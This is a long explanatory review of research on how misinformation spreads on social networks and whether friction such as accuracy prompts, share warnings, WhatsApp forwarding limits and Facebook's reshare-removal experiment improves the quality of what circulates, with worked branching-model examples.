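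Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence. It also reduced the share of connections within a party, but only to about 87 percent, and it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

The simulated users may be more predictable than real people, although two other language models produced the same broad patterns. The simulation also didn't measure whether posts were true, and it had no downvotes or shared front page, so it doesn't show how an aggregator would have done. It does give a reason not to blame recommendation engines for every division on a social network. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) goes further with a simpler model, in which communities become politically uniform even though no user prefers like-minded company.

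### What counts as a post, and who removes it

*Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2026) measures exaggeration rather than falsehood. It covers 13,060 posts from 330 accounts on six platforms and checks them for five kinds of overstatement, such as emotionally loaded wording and claims that an event "changes everything". An account's score is the percentage of its posts that contain each kind, averaged over the five kinds. The average score was 7.7 for X, 3.3 for YouTube, 1.5 for Bluesky, 1.0 for the Chinese site Weibo, and 0.8 for both Reddit and newsletters.

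Most of X's score came from replies to the posts. Yu and colleagues combined each X post with the first five replies the site showed, but collected no replies from the other platforms. Without the replies, X scored 2.1, still higher than Reddit but no longer clearly different from YouTube. The comparison therefore left out Reddit's comments, where its arguments take place. The researchers also chose the accounts by hand, and the software detected only 38 percent of the loaded language that human readers noticed. Reddit's low score is good evidence that the sampled posts were restrained in tone, but not that the discussions beneath them were.

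*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (Goel, Sahnan and colleagues, 2023) compared cascades on Reddit, Twitter and Gab. Because users rarely reshare posts on Reddit, the study counted the tree of comments under a post there and the chain of reshares on the other two sites. A long argument under a Reddit post therefore counted as a large cascade, even if it brought the post no new readers.

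Links are also an imperfect guide to what people believe. Voat's users posted many links to left-leaning news, but nearly 90 percent of these appeared in just six communities, most of them alt-right or devoted to conspiracy theories. Di Martino and colleagues suspect that users posted this news to mock it. A method that treats every link as an endorsement would make those users look more moderate than they were.

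Moderation is harder still to separate from voting. The 2020 study of COVID-19 grouped Reddit with Gab as a less regulated platform, while Goel and colleagues described Reddit as strongly moderated. Both descriptions fit parts of the site, because moderators are much stricter in some subreddits than in others. When moderators delete unreliable links, the links that remain make voters look more discerning than they are. Reddit also bans entire subreddits, including r/The_Donald in June 2020. The COVID-19 data end four months before that ban, so a later sample would have excluded one of the site's largest sources of unreliable news.

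Reddit's new For You feed may allow a better test. If researchers can get the data, they could compare what the same people see before and after October 2026, or on the For You and Following tabs. Both comparisons would keep the moderators and most of the users the same, although people who choose the Following tab may already differ from those who don't.

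## When does slowing the spread improve quality, and when does it only reduce volume?

In a mathematical model, researchers can change only how easily posts spread and keep the people the same, which they can't do when comparing platforms. The main models differ on whether slowing the spread of all posts improves the quality of what circulates, because they are based on different assumptions about how falsehoods come to spread more than true claims.

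### Equal friction on unequal posts

The simplest model is the branching process behind the earlier formula for average cascade size, 1/(1 − R). Suppose a true story about lead in a school's drinking water has a reproduction number, R, of 0.90, and a false rumour about the same school has an R of 0.95. The platform then adds friction that cuts all resharing by a fifth, regardless of content.

| | R before | Average cascade before | R after | Average cascade after |
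|---|---|---|---|---|
| True story | 0.90 | 10 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| False rumour | 0.95 | 20 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| True sharers per false sharer | | 0.50 | | 0.86 |

The friction improves the overall mix even though it reduces sharing of both posts by the same proportion at any given step of the cascade. With or without friction, there are 0.95 people sharing the false rumour for every 0.90 sharing the true post one step from the original, and about 1.7 for every one ten steps away. But the reduction compounds, removing a fifth of the sharers at the first step and almost 90 percent at the tenth. A larger share of the false rumour's audience is in those late steps, so it loses proportionally more. The earlier example of a delay that halved all sharing left the ratio of true to false unchanged because it covered a single decision to share, with no chain after it.

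If the true story spreads better, friction lowers its share of the sharing instead. With R at 0.95 for the true story and 0.90 for the false one, the true story has two sharers for every sharer of the false one before friction, but only 1.17 afterwards. If both have the same R, the ratio doesn't change and friction only reduces the amount of sharing.

Even in the favourable case, friction cannot reduce the share of sharers who spread false stories below the false share of original posts, because very strong friction would leave only the original posters. If people start nine true stories for every false one, with the same reproduction numbers as in the table, friction lowers that share from 18 to 11 percent, and even stronger friction could not bring it below 10 percent.

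Friction that improves the ratio of true to false shares also prevents some true shares. For one true story and one false one, the friction prevents about 16 false shares and about 6 true ones. With nine true stories for every false one, it still prevents 16 false shares but also prevents 58 true ones. It would then do good overall only if a false share did at least 3.7 times as much harm as a true share did good.

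The size of the effect depends on how close R is to 1. If both reproduction numbers were half as large, the same friction would move the ratio only from 0.95 to 0.97. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* treats as a central question whether a modest reduction in individual sharing can cause a much larger fall in misinformation overall, and cites simulations in which it does. In the branching model, this happens for rumours that were close to taking off, but not for the great majority of posts, which hardly anyone would have reshared anyway.

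Giving each item its own reproduction number is realistic. In *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2019) used early retweets to estimate how infectious each item was, and these estimates improved predictions of how far it would spread. Whether false items are usually more infectious is a separate question.

### Does false news spread further?

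The best-known evidence that they are comes from Twitter. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017. According to Science News, these concerned some 2,400 stories. The researchers counted any claim made in a tweet as "news", whether or not a journalist had reported it. Six fact-checking organisations supplied the verdicts, and they agreed with one another at least 95 percent of the time. To find the cascades, the researchers looked for replies that linked to a fact-check, then worked back to the tweets that prompted them.

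Users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Retweet cascades of true claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Some false cascades extended 19 steps from the original tweet, while no true cascade went more than ten.

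Vosoughi and colleagues suspect that false claims spread more than true ones because they are more novel. False claims differed more from what their sharers had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days, and they drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the retweets. The gap between false and true claims remained when they removed bots, and influential accounts don't explain it either, because people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average.

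The branching example requires a gap of only about 6 percent between the reproduction numbers, so a gap near 70 percent would be more than enough. However, one story can have many cascades, because each person who tweets it independently starts a new one. True stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades, so comparing individual cascades understates how widely true stories spread. This pattern would strengthen the case for friction on resharing. Such friction leaves original tweets alone, so a true story that spreads through many small cascades would lose less reach than a rumour that depends on a few very large ones.

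The sample may also be unusual, because most accurate news never attracts a fact-check, so the true claims in the data are ones that somebody had doubted. To test for this bias, three students checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the results were nearly identical. But the researchers had found those cascades with software that detects rumours, so the second test also compared true rumours with false ones. It does not show how a false rumour compares with an ordinary newspaper report.

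An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, by Friggeri and colleagues, found by contrast that true rumours had more shares each than false ones and that the two hardly differed in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that result less conclusive because the sample was smaller and predates the growth of false news after 2013. The gap may also vary with a rumour's tone. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that true rumours spread more widely when their language was negative, and false ones when it was positive. Each standard deviation of more positive wording went with a 61 percent larger cascade for false rumours, relative to true ones. A friction that improves the mix of true and false rumours on one topic could therefore worsen it on another.

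In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the Twitter data from which Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false news spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. These findings overlap, because a cascade that reaches many people has to be deep or broad, or both, as Ugander explained to Stanford Engineering. Juul and Ugander therefore compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. The method can detect such differences, since cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed from one another after the same matching.

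False cascades are still larger in this reanalysis, but it suggests that true and false claims spread through much the same process and differ mainly in how infectious they are, as the branching example assumes. Ugander told Stanford News (2021) that if false stories travelled in unusually long chains, platforms could warn people about any story that had passed from person to person many times. But among stories with the same reach, chain length is a poor guide to accuracy, so such a warning would mostly pick out popular stories.

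The long chains in the branching example are harder to defend. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* examined 192,209 cascades containing 12.4 million retweets, and 91 percent of the retweets came directly from the original tweet. Almost half of the cascades had no second step, and 82.5 percent had three steps or fewer. In cascades like these, friction acts only once on most sharers, so its effect compounds little. Suppose 91 percent of sharers come directly from one famous account and the rest follow with an R of 0.09. Cutting all resharing by a fifth would then reduce the total by about 22 percent, compared with 79 percent for the false rumour in the first example. True and false posts would lose nearly the same proportion, so quality would barely change.

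Equal friction should therefore improve quality most where rumours pass from person to person, as in private messages, and least where a celebrity or recommendation engine delivers a post directly to a large audience.

### A simulation in which friction alone does nothing

*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) reports a less encouraging result for friction, from a simulated network of 1,000 users. As on real platforms, a few users have very many followers. Each user's feed shows the 15 most recent posts from the accounts they follow. On each turn, a user is equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from the feed.

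Every post has two fixed scores between 0 and 1, one for quality and one for how engaging it is. The software draws the scores independently, with low scores more likely than high ones, so excellent posts are on average just as engaging as poor ones. Users initially respond only to engagement, so they are four times as likely to reshare a post that scores 0.8 for engagement as one that scores 0.2.

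Friction applies only to resharing. With probability f, a prompt stops the user from resharing a post, because the user either reconsiders or fails a short quiz. The prompt may also teach the user to choose posts by quality instead of engagement, which the user then does with probability ℓ on each later occasion. The researchers ran each combination of f and ℓ 50 times, each time until the average quality of the posts in people's feeds stabilized.

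Without learning, more friction reduced the number of reshares but did not improve quality. New posts have an average quality of one-third, and the feeds stayed around that level. With friction (f) at 0.1, prompts blocked one attempted reshare in ten, or 5 percent of everything users did. With learning, this raised average quality to 0.41 when ℓ was 0.5 and to 0.47 when ℓ was 1.

The rank correlation between a post's quality and its popularity was about 0 without learning. With learning, it peaked at 0.139, when f was 0.2, so popularity was a poor guide to quality even then.

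Raising f above 0.1 did not improve average quality further, however well users learned. When a prompt blocks users, they can't use what they have learned on that occasion. A single prompt can teach a user permanently, so there is little need to repeat it. At f = 0.1, users see a prompt about once every 20 actions, so nearly everyone soon has the chance to learn. If f were 1, nobody could reshare anything, and feeds would again contain only new posts of average quality.

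The result for friction alone follows almost directly from the simulation's rules. Quality is unrelated to engagement, and the prompts appear regardless of either, so good and bad posts have the same reproduction number. The branching model gives the same result in that case. If poor posts had been more engaging, as false ones appear to be in the Twitter data, friction alone would probably have raised quality a little, because feeds would have contained fewer reshared posts and more new ones. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against friction on a platform where falsehoods spread more easily than true posts.

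The benefit of learning is also an assumption. Jahn and colleagues chose the values of ℓ rather than estimating them from real users, who might forget a quiz by the next day or learn only how to click through it. The prompt they propose would test people on the platform's community standards, such as its definition of misinformation. People can know that definition without knowing whether a particular claim about the water is true. The journal version, *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (2025), calls the simulations preliminary and proposes a field experiment. In November 2025, the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* described that experiment as the next step and said it would take place on a simulated platform if no large company would cooperate.

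### When messages change as they travel

In both models so far, a post stays the same however many people share it. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022), in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, start from the children's game of Telephone, in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it along a line. They cite a real case from London, where somebody tweeted an invitation to watch a "street style shooting" in Oxford Circus, meaning the filming of a commercial. Within minutes, other users were reporting a shooting in progress and telling people to stay safe.

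In the model, a question has two possible answers, such as "the water contains lead" and "it doesn't". People scattered through a network learn something about the answer directly and tell their contacts, who tell theirs. At each step, a person passes the message on with probability p, and the message may flip to the opposite answer, by accident or because someone prefers the other version. Flips in one direction may be more common than in the other. The person at the end can't tell how far a message has come and believes whichever answer arrives more often.

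Suppose the water does contain lead. Let b be the chance at each step that a true message becomes false, and a the chance that a false one becomes true again. After t steps, the share of surviving messages that are true is:

(a + b × (1 − a − b)^t) / (a + b)

If 15 percent of true messages flip at each step and false ones never flip back, 85 percent are true after one step, 52 percent after four and 44 percent after five. When the two rates are equal, true messages always keep a slight majority. When they are unequal, one of the two possible truths eventually loses its majority. The number of steps at which this happens is:

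log(½ × (1 − smaller rate / larger rate)) / log(1 − a − b)

With rates of 10 and 3 percent, for example, false messages overtake true ones after about 7.5 steps. A platform could therefore limit depth, the number of times a message can be forwarded in succession, to seven. If it can't tell a forwarded message from a new one, perhaps because it encrypts them, it can instead limit breadth, the number of people each user can forward a message to. A breadth limit still lets distant messages through, but they make up a smaller share of what people receive, because the number of distant sources grows fastest when everyone has many contacts.

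Jackson and colleagues illustrate both limits with a network four levels deep. Each person hears from three others, and 15 percent of true messages become false at each step.

| Limit | True messages received | False messages received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 63 |
| Depth: no messages from the fourth level | 22 | 18 |
| Breadth: each person hears from two others on average | 19 | 12 |

With either limit, most of the messages the reader sees are true instead of false, but the reader loses more than half of the true messages. The figures for the breadth limit also look favorable by chance, since the model's formula gives an average of about 16 true messages and 15 false ones for a network of that size.

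In a network of unlimited depth where people pass on a fifth of what they receive and the flip rates are 10 and 3 percent, true messages stay in the majority as long as people have fewer than 4.6 contacts on average. To get the largest surplus of true over false messages, a platform would set a tighter limit, about 4.1 according to the published formula, though the paper's text gives 1.83. A company that earns money from traffic would have a reason to prefer the looser limit.

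*Learning through the Grapevine* (2018), a working paper by the same three economists that treats learning more fully, shows that a reader who is even slightly unsure of the flip rates learns nothing from very long chains, however many messages arrive. With rates of 10 and 3 percent, about 77 percent of very distant messages will give the answer that the flips favour, whichever answer is true. A reader could learn from ten thousand such messages how people distort the story, but not whether there is lead in the water.

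This model is closely related to the branching process. The number of contacts multiplied by p acts as the reproduction number, R, so a breadth limit improves quality as the friction in the first example did, by removing a larger share of distant messages than of near ones. This happens even if nobody starts a false rumour. Suppose a true post has an R of 0.95 and, as before, 15 percent of true versions flip at each step. The post gains 19 sharers on average, of whom about 4 pass on the true version and 15 a false one. If resharing falls by a fifth, an average of 1.8 people share the true version and 1.3 a false one. The true version then has more sharers on average, although true and false versions are equally easy to pass on.

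There is good evidence that messages change as they spread online. Jackson and colleagues cite a study by Adamic and colleagues of popular memes on Facebook. People reposted one meme more than 470,000 times in over 100,000 variants, with a change in about 11 percent of copies. But most wording changes don't turn a true claim into a false one, and a retweet button copies the text exactly. The model therefore fits rumours that people retell in their own words better than it fits one-tap reshares. It also suggests that some kinds of friction carry a risk. Making people write their own summary before sharing would slow the chain but give each person a new opportunity to get the story wrong.

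Altered versions may also spread further than the original, whereas the 2022 model gives both the same chance of surviving each step. *Consume, Modify, Share (CMS)* found in simulations that modified information always reached more of a network than unmodified information, and 1.2 to 2.7 times as much when it spread through weak ties. If the altered version were false, it would have both advantages, and limits on sharing would help more than either model predicts on its own.

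Jackson and colleagues mention two effects that the model leaves out. People tend to know others like themselves, so one group may exaggerate a danger while another plays it down. Tight limits would then cut people off from versions that might correct their group's bias. But limits also make it harder for a lie to go viral, which could discourage people from inventing one.

### Why the models disagree

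The models differ less in how friction works than in how accuracy relates to distance from the source. Friction that applies equally to everything always removes more of the material that has travelled far, so it improves average quality only if that material is worse than material closer to its source.

| Model | Is distant material worse? | Effect of equal friction on quality | Assumption that matters most |
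|---|---|---|---|
| Branching process, false posts more infectious | Yes, because falsehoods survive more steps | Improves | False posts have a higher R, and chains are long |
| Branching process, true posts more infectious | No, it is better | Worsens | True posts have a higher R |
| Jahn and colleagues, no learning | No, quality is unrelated to spread | None | Quality and engagement are independent |
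| Jahn and colleagues, with learning | No, it is better once users choose by quality | A little improves it, but a lot doesn't | Prompts teach people to recognise quality |
| Jackson and colleagues | Yes, because messages change on the way | Improves | People alter messages, more often in one direction |

In the simulation with learning, friction does harm as well as good. Once users have learned to choose by quality, resharing lifts good posts above the average, and further prompts hinder it. The same reversal occurs in the branching process when true posts spread better than false ones. A platform that made its users more discerning would therefore have a reason to reduce friction afterwards.

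None of these models allows for people learning more about a claim while it spreads. A delay could improve quality if it gave a reporter time to phone the school, or a fact-checker time to publish before most people had seen the rumour. A delay might also protect independent judgement. Garland and colleagues cite a review of group problem-solving which suggests that groups reach better answers when they keep considering several solutions for longer, and they argue that friction can slow a group's rush to agreement. The comparison with news is imperfect, because people working on a shared problem can often test a solution, while most people who see a post about lead in the water can't test the water.

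Limits on forwarding, such as WhatsApp's, don't require anyone to decide what is true, an advantage that Duke Today (2022) emphasises in its account of the work by Jackson and colleagues. But the platform still has to know whether falsehoods are spreading further on its service than the truth. To find out, somebody has to check at least a sample of what people share, and the company can't read the messages on an encrypted service.

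## What happens when sharing is made harder?

Researchers can assume in a model that a prompt stops one share in ten, but they have to test it on people to learn how many shares it prevents and how many of those contained false information. Platforms and researchers have tested two kinds of friction. Prompts and warnings interrupt people who are about to share but still let them go ahead. Limits on forwarding or resharing restrict what anyone can pass on, whatever they think of it.

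### Explaining a headline before sharing it

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tested an unusually demanding prompt on 501 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They looked at 24 political headlines, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts, and rated how likely they would be to share each one, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). Before each rating, 241 of them had to explain how they knew the headline was true or false.

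The explanation task lowered people's average willingness to share false headlines from 2.11 to 1.79 and left it at about 2.2 for true headlines. Discernment, the difference between the two ratings, was 0.06 points in the control group and 0.41 among people who did the task. The proportion who said they were likely to share at least one false headline fell from 57 to 39 percent.

Participants had already seen half of the headlines earlier in the experiment. The task lowered ratings by 0.42 points for false headlines that were new to them, but by only 0.22 for false headlines they had seen before. Fazio suggests that familiar headlines seemed truer, so people were less likely to decide against sharing them. A prompt may therefore work best soon after a rumour starts to spread, when a platform is least likely to know that it is false.

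The experiment can't show which part of the task made the difference. Participants had to slow down, search their memories and think about accuracy, and Fazio thinks any of these could be the cause. Few people seem likely to write an explanation every time they share something. Even in a paid study, 12 people in the explanation group gave up partway, compared with 5 in the control group.

### Reminding people about accuracy

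An accuracy prompt takes much less effort. Typically, people rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline, or read that most other people care about accuracy, before they decide what to share. The theory is that people can often tell true headlines from false ones but aren't thinking about accuracy when they share. The platform doesn't have to decide which posts are false.

In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments their group completed between 2017 and 2020, including unpublished ones, with 26,863 participants in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines fell from 0.341 to 0.309, while willingness to share true headlines hardly changed, going from 0.396 to 0.404. Discernment rose by 72 percent, a large figure partly because discernment was so low to begin with.

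Combinations of prompts reduced the sharing of false headlines by 16.5 percent, about twice as much as a single rating task did, but the two results came from different sets of experiments. The effect was larger among older people and among those who paid more attention. It did not fade significantly from one headline to the next, but the experiments each took place in a single sitting, so they didn't test how people would respond after a month of prompts.

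*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* extended the test of accuracy prompts to more than 34,000 people and found a similar reduction, of 9.4 percent, for false headlines about COVID-19. Other interventions also help. *Combating misinformation* tested nine prominent ones on 33,233 Americans under identical conditions and found that a wide variety improved discernment.

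The wording of a prompt affects what people stop sharing. In one series of experiments, researchers asked people to help solve the problem of misinformation instead of quietly reminding them about accuracy. Participants became less willing to share false posts, but also less willing to share true and harmless ones.

Posts from politicians people support may be a harder test. In *The Misleading count*, Pretus, Javeed and colleagues (2024) wrote inaccurate posts on divisive subjects such as immigration and attributed them to leaders of each participant's own party. When an accuracy question appeared on the post itself, the number of Americans likely to share it fell by 5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Across the experiments, showing a count of fellow party members who had marked the post as misleading reduced the number of people likely to share it by about 25 percent.

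Pretus and colleagues also showed British voters a Twitter tag that called a post misleading and blocked users from sharing it. When asked whether they would pass the post on another way, such as by screenshot, 34 percent fewer participants said they were likely to than for posts without a tag. The extra effort may explain part of that reduction, but participants also saw that Twitter considered the post misleading. All the posts in these experiments were inaccurate, so we can't tell from the results whether people became more discerning or only more reluctant to share.

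### From surveys to real feeds

Survey participants know that researchers are watching, and they don't actually share anything. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and nine other researchers, several of them at Meta, 2024) describes two trials that showed accuracy prompts to real users as advertisements.

The Facebook trial covered 33 million people. Over three weeks, Meta replaced an average of 3.2 advertisements per person in the treatment group with tips, short videos or other messages about accuracy, while the control group saw ordinary advertisements. The researchers then counted posts that fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software had identified as misinformation.

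Most people in the trial had shared no misinformation in the week before it began, and the prompts had no detectable effect on them. Among the 6.5 percent who had, the prompts reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6 percent. That is a drop of 0.057 percentage points from about 2.2 percent, or roughly one fewer sharer for every 1,750 of these people. They shared about as many other posts as before. But the researchers detected no effect on misinformation over the full three weeks.

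The Twitter trial involved 75,763 users and much more repetition. People in the treatment group saw about three accuracy advertisements a day for at least eight days. The advertisements were drawn from 50 videos so that users wouldn't learn to ignore them. Among active users who had previously shared low-quality content, the chance of sharing more of it fell by 3.7 to 6.3 percent.

Lin and Pennycook conclude that people need frequent reminders, which fits both results. But the trials also differed in their audiences and in how they measured misinformation, so the number of reminders may not be the only reason why their results differed. Advertisements are easy to scroll past. A prompt that appeared when someone pressed the share button would be harder to miss and might have a larger effect.

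Two trials published in 2025 show how fragile such findings can be. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes advertising campaigns that targeted 967,640 users of Twitter, now X, with either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video. The researchers attributed their lack of clear results mainly to people not watching the video. They also found that measuring effects over one hour, six hours or a day could produce different and even opposite results, all statistically significant. The one-hour result on Facebook should therefore be treated with caution, even though that trial was far larger.

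### Facebook's warning on shares

Facebook has also shown warnings to users who try to share certain posts. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers at the company, describes a box that appears after a user presses "Share". Facebook used it for news more than 90 days old, articles that fact-checkers had found to be misinformation, and posts about COVID-19 or vaccines. The box explains why it has appeared and lets the user continue or go back.

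The researchers tested the COVID-19 version of the box by showing it to one of two equally large groups of users. Software chose the links by looking for words related to the virus, so both accurate and false reports triggered the box. The box gave basic information about the link's source website and pointed users to Facebook's COVID-19 page.

Users shown the warning cancelled the share 46 percent of the time, but they pressed "Go back" only 4.5 percent of the time. In the other cancellations they clicked outside the box, perhaps because they had changed their minds, but perhaps by accident or out of irritation. The paper doesn't report how often people in the control group started to share a link and then gave up, so the warning probably prevented fewer than 46 percent of shares.

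Many users soon got used to the warning. Among those who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first time and the tenth, though it levelled off from about the fifth. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues take the levelling off as evidence that the warning stays useful. But the users who saw it this often were the ones who most often tried to share links about COVID-19, so the warning lost much of its effect on the people who could spread the most.

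The group that received warnings also saw less misinformation. Its views of posts that fact-checkers had marked as false fell by 5.25 percent overall and by 12.9 percent for links about health. Views of all links fell by only 0.44 percent, and views of all health links by 1.53 percent. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues don't explain why a warning about what people share would change what they see. They expected a larger effect on the people who would have received the cancelled shares, but they didn't measure it in this experiment.

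These percentages suggest that the warning improved the mix of posts as well as reducing the volume. It may still have removed far more harmless views than harmful ones. If one in every hundred views of a health link was of a post that fact-checkers had marked as false, the warning would have removed about 13 views of those posts and 140 views of other posts for every 10,000 views. Some of those other posts would also have been false, but many would have been accurate.

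### Other prompts before posting

Twitter's prompt to open an article before retweeting it was meant to discourage people from sharing stories after reading only the headline. In September 2020, the company said that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt. That is a large change in behaviour, but people may open an article without reading it, and the figure doesn't show whether the articles they went on to share were more accurate. The prompt should help most when an article is more careful than its headline, and less when the full text of a false story is just as persuasive.

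*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested prompts meant to calm people down. Among participants who had chosen to share disinformation, 66 percent still did so after a prompt that distracted them, 70 percent after one that asked them to consider another perspective, and 78 percent after an existing type of prompt. Everyone in this comparison had already decided to share, so the number of sharers could only fall, and some people might have changed their minds if simply asked again.

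Twitter also asked users to reconsider replies that its software flagged as offensive. Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico reported in 2022 that users who received these prompts posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than a control group. They cancelled about 9 percent of the tweets that triggered a prompt, revised 22 percent and sent the rest unchanged. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets later on, so some of them may have learned from the prompts. Jahn and colleagues' simulation also depended on lasting learning, though its users had to learn to recognise quality.

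Nextdoor's form for reporting a suspicious person was stricter because it rejected descriptions based on race alone. Garland and colleagues add that a pop-up told users to focus on behaviour instead of appearance, and that the form asked about hair, build, clothing and shoes.

The 75 percent fall in racial profiling that Nextdoor reported therefore combines at least two effects. Some users probably thought again, as the company said it had intended, but the form also blocked the most obvious cases even when users had not reconsidered. If the blocking had the larger effect, a gentle reminder without it would achieve much less.

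The 50 percent rise in abandoned reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people gave up before. It could mean a rise from 10 to 15 of every 100 reports, or from 40 to 60. Abandoning a report that contains only a stranger's race does the neighbourhood no harm. But someone who has just seen a break-in may not have the patience for a list of questions either, so a form like this is riskier when a warning is urgent.

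### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

A limit on forwarding restricts sharing even if users don't reconsider what they send, and WhatsApp can apply one without reading their encrypted messages. Garland and colleagues note that WhatsApp tried such limits particularly in places such as India, where misinformation had contributed to unrest and lynchings.

In 2018, WhatsApp stopped users in India from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, and in January 2019 it extended this limit worldwide. In April 2020, it stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if the message had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. The company said that the five-chat limit had reduced forwarding by 25 percent worldwide and that the one-chat limit had reduced the number of these "highly forwarded" messages by 70 percent.

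The 70 percent drop applies only to messages that had already been forwarded many times, not to all forwarding. Both figures come from WhatsApp and compare periods before and after a change, without a control group. They also don't separate true messages from false ones. The tighter limit arrived in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it would have slowed a chain message with the correct address of a new testing centre as well as one with a fake cure.

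Melo and colleagues (2019) modelled the effect of forwarding limits using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Their simulations treated a message like an infection passing between groups. Limits could make a message take up to ten times as long to spread, but they did not stop a highly infectious one. This would happen if the limits lowered the message's reproduction number but left it above 1. The delay would give fact-checkers more time to respond, but it would slow an urgent warning just as much.

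Determined users can avoid the limits altogether. In *Fact and Friction*, Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami (2023) examined how WhatsApp's restrictions worked. They confirmed many of the company's claims about the restrictions but also found many ways around them. An organised campaign has more reason to look for these workarounds than someone forwarding a message to relatives, so the limits may slow ordinary users more than the people who do the most harm.

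### Twitter's push towards quoting

In October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter added a step to retweeting. People who tried to retweet a post saw a box inviting them to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". They could still retweet without commenting by leaving the box empty, which took only one extra tap.

Twitter hoped that prompting people to add a comment before retweeting would make them think more about what they shared. In December, it reported that people had posted more quote tweets, but that 45 percent of these contained a single word of agreement and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters. Retweets and quote tweets together fell by 20 percent. The company decided the change had not led to more thoughtful sharing and restored the old retweet button.

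One extra tap greatly reduced sharing, but little evidence suggests that it made people reflect. Twitter's figures don't show whether the lost shares were mostly true or false, and the company made several other changes around the election that may have contributed to the fall. In an outside analysis, the economists Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales found that sharing fell more for left-leaning news outlets than for right-leaning ones. Friction that applies equally to everyone can therefore change the political balance of what circulates if some groups respond to it more than others.

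### A Facebook feed without reshares

During the same election, Meta and a group of outside academics tested a more drastic change. They removed all reshared posts from some consenting users' Facebook feeds for three months, from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Reshares normally made up about a quarter of the posts people saw, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*

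Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that the researchers gave these feeds to a random subset of 23,000 users. R Street Institute puts the number of participants at 7,730, which may be the size of that subset. The table below combines results from these two accounts with results from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) and Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

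| Outcome | Effect of removing reshares |
|---|---|
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Fell by nearly a third |
| Political news | Fell |
| Uncivil content | Rose |
| Politically like-minded content | Fell from 53.7% to 51.1% of the feed |
| Content from the other political side | Fell from 20.7% to 19.7% of the feed |
| Politically moderate content | Rose from 22.6% to 26.2% of the feed |
| Time spent on Facebook | Fell by about 5% |
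| News knowledge | Fell among participants |
| Affective polarisation | No detectable change |

By one measure, information quality improved, because people saw less from untrustworthy sources. But they also knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, the study's lead author, told Princeton SPIA that reshares spread some misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so people are better informed with them. The loss of knowledge was clear among participants, but according to Iyer, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook's US users more broadly.

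The increase in uncivil content may seem odd, since reshares have a reputation for spreading outrage. One possible explanation is the kind of posts that replaced them. The proportion of posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the proportion from groups rose by 8 and from pages by 2. Political discussions in groups can be at least as heated as what friends reshare, though the published summaries don't establish that this shift caused the increase.

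Removing reshares didn't measurably change how people felt about the other party, their trust in the media or their belief that the election was legitimate. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the same election, which cut by about 70 percent what people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This reduced exposure to bad sources more than removing reshares did, but it had no clear effect on attitudes either. The average user had seen little from these sources to begin with, so there wasn't much to remove. A small minority saw far more, and an average could hide an effect on them.

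### From individuals to whole networks

The participants in the Facebook experiment lost reshares from their own feeds, but their friends did not, and publishers still had reason to write posts that people would reshare. If Facebook removed resharing for everyone, some of those posts might never appear, and original posts might change too. An experiment on scattered individuals can't measure these effects.

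In trials of prompts, researchers can measure whether a participant shares less, but not how that affects resharing by others, because most of the participant's friends are in the control group or outside the trial. WhatsApp's limits and Twitter's new retweet box applied to whole networks at once, so the companies' totals include any such effects. But without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the change the friction caused.

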